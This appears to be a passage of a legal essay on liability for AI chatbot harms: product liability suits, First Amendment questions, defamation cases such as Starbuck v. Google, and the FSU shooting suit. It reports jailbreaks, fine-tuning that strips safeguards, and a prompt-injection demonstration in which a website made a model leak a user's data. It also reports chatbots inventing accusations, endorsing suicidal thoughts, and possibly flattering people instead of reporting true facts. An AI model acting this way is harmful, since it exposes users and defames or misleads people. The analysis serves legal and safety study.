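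No court ever decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and also settled four other cases, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, other judges are free to reject it.

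Plaintiffs have nevertheless adopted the approach widely. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In April Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck v. Meta*, refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a related federal suit that includes a strict liability claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. His ruling depended on whether the state litigation would resolve everything in the federal case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

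Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly claiming that it presented harmful products as safe. Such claims concern the company's own statements about its products, so a court need not decide whose speech the chatbot's answers are.

Congress could settle the product question. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

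### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Even a statute could not override the First Amendment, so liability depends heavily on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that it did at that stage, but she allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting are also contesting a First Amendment defence.

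The companion essay by Volokh, Lemley and Henderson relies partly on the same right. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) makes a similar argument from *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people request delivery of foreign communist propaganda. The senders included foreign governments whose rights were doubtful, but the Americans who wanted the mail could assert their own rights. On this view, a model's output can be protected even though the model has no rights. EFF adds that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of developers and users, and that without protection the government might ban chatbots that criticize it.

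Peter Salib answers that speech is protected only if its speaker has constitutional rights, which an AI system does not. He argues that the developer is not the speaker either, because it built the system to produce almost any message, including many that nobody at the company has thought of or would endorse. Nor is the user, who asks the question but does not write the answer. Salib would treat AI output as something that helps people speak and listen, much as a loudspeaker does, so laws restricting it would face a less demanding constitutional test. Garcia's lawyers similarly argued that words are not speech unless they reflect a human intention to communicate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

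The listeners' argument seems stronger on whether the First Amendment applies at all, since a ban on chatbots that discuss abortion would restrict what people can learn. But some injury suits could still succeed. Defamation law already punishes some protected kinds of expression when the speaker is at fault, and Dobson Santiago would leave claims about a system's functional design outside the First Amendment.

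That boundary is hard to apply to a chatbot. Dobson Santiago observes that a lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever its manual says, but if a company designs a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is the language itself. Missing age checks are easier to treat as a pure design defect. To decide a claim that the model was too affectionate, or too ready to agree with a delusion, a jury must judge what the model wrote, which raises the First Amendment objection again.

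## Who answers when a user defeats the safeguards, and does testing raise or lower the risk?

A company facing a claim over a chatbot's harmful answer can try to blame the user who prompted it. How well that defense works depends mainly on what the user asked for and how much the user altered the system.

### Four prompts about Brian Lee

Henderson and colleagues use four prompts about a man they call Brian Lee to illustrate how responsibility can move from company to user. The model's answer to each prompt falsely describes Lee as a robber.

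1. An open request for information about Brian Lee.
2. A question about which crimes Lee has committed.
3. A request for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night.
4. A request for a story about a robbery by someone named Brian Lee.

The first user wanted facts, and the company's system gave a false statement. Henderson and colleagues think the same is probably true of the second user, even though that user's question presumes that Lee has committed crimes. The fourth user knows that the answer is fiction, so the answer doesn't defame Lee. If that user then posts the story without saying it is made up, the user has communicated the falsehood, and Henderson and colleagues would not hold the company liable.

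The third prompt is ambiguous because the user may want an invented case against Lee, or may already believe Lee is guilty and want evidence. The company cannot tell which from the prompt alone. A court can question the user later, as happened in *Walters*, where the journalist's disbelief helped OpenAI.

A company might argue that the user causes every output, because the software only responds to requests. Courts have accepted a version of this argument in copyright cases, where they treated an automatic response as the user's act, not the operator's. Henderson and colleagues doubt this argument would work for generative AI. They expect courts to hold a company responsible for designing a system that answers prompts, even if no employee decides how to answer a particular one.

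Users may face more legal risk than companies, especially if they deliberately prompt a falsehood or share an answer they know may be invented. Lawyers and others with a professional duty of care may be liable even if they didn't realize that chatbots make things up. But a user who innocently repeats a false claim about a public figure may lack the state of mind required for liability, and if the company lacks it too, the victim can't successfully sue either of them.

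### Jailbreaks and altered models

In Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley's jailbreak example, a user manipulates a model into generating abuse and connects it to social media to bully a large number of vulnerable people. Because the user planned the campaign, a court might treat the user as a superseding cause, meaning that the user's later act relieves the company of responsibility. Henderson and colleagues think the case for holding the user liable gets stronger the more the user has modified the system, through elaborate prompts or fine-tuning.

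A victim could still sue the company for negligence, arguing that reasonable precautions would have prevented the manipulation. Courts generally ask whether the later wrongdoing was foreseeable, and a defendant usually can't escape liability by pointing to misuse it should have guarded against. Jailbreaks are easy to foresee. By 2023, users of a public website were voting on which ones OpenAI had not yet blocked.

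That alone doesn't make the company negligent, because every known safeguard sometimes fails. The victim would need to identify a reasonable precaution that the company left out. One candidate is a separate filter that checks the model's text before anyone receives it. Nearly every internet platform uses similar software to find content that breaks its rules. The victim would have a harder time arguing that the company should have made the model revise each answer several times, since every round adds cost and delay.

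The user's purpose matters as well as their ingenuity. The short phrase that led Bard to invent allegations against Henderson got past a safeguard, but it was still part of a request for facts, so it is more like the second Brian Lee prompt than the fourth. Someone who spends hours extracting a particular accusation has much less reason to believe it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Henderson and colleagues say that outsiders who fine-tune a model for an explicitly harmful purpose could meet even the demanding standards for aiding a crime if their state of mind can be proved, and their choice of training data may help prove it. The original developer would have a stronger superseding-cause defence than in a jailbreak case, although a plaintiff might answer that it was careless to release a model whose safeguards outsiders could easily train away. If the altered model is free software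 that individuals pass around, there may be no company to sue that could pay damages.

Sometimes the user is the victim. Security researchers have shown that a malicious website can manipulate a model that reads it. In one demonstration, a researcher's website extracted a user's data, including earlier parts of the conversation. The company could then blame the website's owner but not the user, and it would have to explain what it had done about a weakness researchers had already publicized.

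### Did the plaintiff induce the output? *Starbuck v. Google*

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google accused the plaintiff, Robby Starbuck, of manipulating its AI. Delaware judge Adams (2026) rejected that argument for now and denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24. Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault, of shooting a man and of taking part in the January 6 Capitol riot. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

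In the opinion, Google's manipulation argument concerns other outputs, which Starbuck presents as admissions by the AI. To show publication, he relies on one stating that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. To show actual malice, he relies on another describing a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google argued that the user count was unreliable, since Starbuck himself alleges that the AI routinely produces falsehoods about him. Google also asked the court to infer that the statement about bias had followed manipulative inputs.

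Adams would not draw that inference. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether success is possible. Adams found it possible that the AI had counted its users correctly "without being improperly manipulated by Starbuck", and that it could examine its own design and report on it accurately. Google can raise the issue again after discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

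The ruling therefore does not settle whether a company is liable for an answer that the plaintiff coaxed from its model. Google may do better once there is evidence. A chatbot can generate a plausible account of its own design or usage as easily as a false accusation, so the supposed admissions prove little unless company records support them. Starbuck must also show that someone else received the statements. Starbuck says the recipients included family and colleagues, and that two other people asked about claims they had seen. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that finding those two people could be a problem later.

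Starbuck's warnings to Google look more promising as evidence. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive, and exchanged emails with an employee. Google's legal department then received written notices dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the notices and did not know which falsehoods they identified. To win, Starbuck must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. Google objected that the notices went to lawyers, not engineers. Adams replied that managing an AI tool is "certainly a team effort" but left open whether the legal department was among those responsible.

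### Could OpenAI have known? The Florida State University suit

A user may not need a jailbreak if each question looks harmless. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that the accused gunman, a student, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She argues that OpenAI should have included a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Her lawyers also call OpenAI negligent for creating a product that did not push back harder against the user (News From The States, 2026).

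OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By late October it was asking the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI also argued that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The court does not appear to have ruled on these motions as of early December 2026.

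OpenAI's lack of knowledge would be a strong defence to a claim of aiding and abetting, but it is a weaker defence to negligence, because the widow's complaint is partly that OpenAI should have been able to spot the danger. Plenty of students might ask when a campus building is busy, so a lot may depend on what else the accused told ChatGPT. If he asked only scattered factual questions, the decision to kill looks like a superseding cause, but if the conversations reveal a plan, the failure to notice it looks more like negligence. Even then, the plaintiffs must establish that OpenAI had a duty, and American tort law generally doesn't require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime without a special relationship, such as a therapist's with a patient.

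### What a company's own tests can prove

The Florida plaintiffs fault OpenAI for not detecting enough, but a company that looks harder for problems also creates evidence of what it knew. Henderson and colleagues write that when a company responds to red-teaming by training its model not to produce a certain kind of harmful answer, a plaintiff can argue that the training shows the company knew about the danger, while the company can argue that it shows reasonable care. Such training may also weaken the company's immunity under Section 230.

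In a negligence case, testing a model and fixing any problems found should usually help the company, and failing to test may look careless. But where a plaintiff must prove the company's recklessness or knowledge, Henderson and colleagues fear that developers will avoid finding out what their models generate, or will deliberately build systems that are hard to understand.

The doctrine of willful blindness, as the Supreme Court applied it in the 2011 patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB*, limits that strategy. A company that refuses to open Brian Lee's complaints might count as willfully blind, but one that never checks for false accusations probably doesn't, because it has no belief about Lee. Henderson and colleagues note that the incentive to stay ignorant would weaken if courts applied the doctrine more broadly or treated general knowledge of a model's errors as enough.

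Red-team findings are probably less dangerous to a company in a defamation case than they first appear, because they tend to show that a model invents accusations, not that it will accuse a particular person. A victim's complaint is much more specific, and Starbuck's case for actual malice relies heavily on such complaints. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also gives companies some protection. It bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence or a defective design, but it does not exclude evidence of what the company learned before the injury.

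Training instructions can be evidence too. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a company that tells its annotators always to be helpful, with no exception for crime, which would be an "egregious—and provable" lapse. An instruction to refuse criminal requests would be easy to add and would count in the company's favor. The example assumes that the annotators are employees, and it may be harder to attribute a contractor's knowledge to the company. Some developers also have the model judge its own answers against a written policy. Annotators might then never see the harmful answer, so the policy becomes important evidence of what the company intended.

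The table uses an invented case in which Brian Lee, a private individual, loses a job offer because the employer reads a chatbot's false claim that he is a robber. The outcomes are estimates, not settled law.

| What the company knew | What it fixed | What the user did | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models sometimes invent accusations | It used the usual safeguards | The employer asked a plain question | Lee probably loses if the court follows *Walters* |
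| Its tests often produced false accusations against private people | Nothing | The employer asked a plain question | Lee has a good negligence claim |
| Lee had reported this exact claim | Nothing | The employer asked a plain question | Lee has a strong case, perhaps even for actual malice |
| Lee had reported this exact claim | It blocked the claim promptly, but the model produced it again in new words | The employer asked a plain question | The company can argue that it took reasonable care |
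| Its tests had revealed a jailbreak | Nothing | Lee's rival used that jailbreak and posted the result as fact | The rival is liable, and the company may be too |
| Its tests had revealed a jailbreak | It blocked that jailbreak | Lee's rival found a new one and posted the result as fact | The rival is liable, and the company probably is not |

### An objective test and a safe harbor

Henderson and colleagues are troubled that companies may escape liability for defamation, at least of public figures, because nobody had the required state of mind. They would drop that requirement for AI-generated speech and apply what they call a modified form of negligence. A company would be liable for a falsehood only if it had not designed its system using standard practices for reducing that risk. They reject strict liability, which they think could shut down a promising industry.

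Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley would add a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows stated practices. The company would then have less reason to fear its own test results, because what it knew would no longer decide the case. They also suggest that the law encourage training with human feedback, and that search engines not use purely generative tools when they claim to identify things on the internet.

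Another suggested practice is notice-and-takedown, under which a developer must act once someone reports a persistent error. This works best when the false text stays posted on a website. A chatbot usually writes a new answer each time, so there may be nothing to take down. In Starbuck's list, for example, the claim about the Capitol riot appears four times in less than two weeks, which gives a company something definite to block, but the details of the sexual misconduct accusations keep changing. People may also abuse the procedure. Some have made up lawsuits and court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove information they disliked, so Henderson and colleagues want protection for truthful content.

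Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley would also consider limits on sensitive topics, by analogy with the rules on how drug companies promote medicines and corporate insiders promote stocks. The law might restrict what a model can generate about such a topic, require a warning, or require a particular design, such as one that only quotes sources.

A test based on standard practice depends on who sets the standard. According to a post about *Walters* on Eric Goldman's blog, a company as large as OpenAI largely sets its own. Ordinary negligence law provides a partial check, because courts can find an industry's common practice inadequate. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though few others in the business supplied them. A safe harbor could remove that check by protecting any company that followed the list, however weak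 the list was. Someone other than the leading firms would need to write the list and keep it current. Henderson and colleagues mention government agency rules or certification of a system's safeguards before release, but do not settle on either.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley warn that liability could push companies to train models to say only flattering things about people, which would be easier than making them accurate. By 2023 several models could classify text as positive or negative with over 97% accuracy on a popular test, while checking facts automatically remained very hard. A model that never criticized anyone would rarely defame anyone, but it would also omit the crimes of historical figures and might omit a sexual predator's record. A safe harbor would need to include a test of whether models still report damaging facts that are true. Otherwise a company could qualify by making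 its model useless for questions about people's misconduct. Flattery also carries some legal risk. In *Randi W.*, a court let a student sue school officials over their false praise.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle because the actual malice rule for public figures comes from the First Amendment, so neither Congress nor a state can replace it with an objective test. Henderson and colleagues reply that the limits on defamation law seem less applicable to an AI system, which has no state of mind. But the rule exists partly to keep fear of damages from suppressing true speech, and their own warning about flattering models suggests that AI companies would respond to that fear too. Unless the Supreme Court made an exception, Starbuck would still have to prove actual malice.

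Much of the proposal could work without such an exception. States may already let private individuals like Brian Lee recover compensation for negligence, a standard close to the proposal's objective test. A safe harbor would give companies more protection than the First Amendment requires, so a legislature could extend it to claims by public figures.
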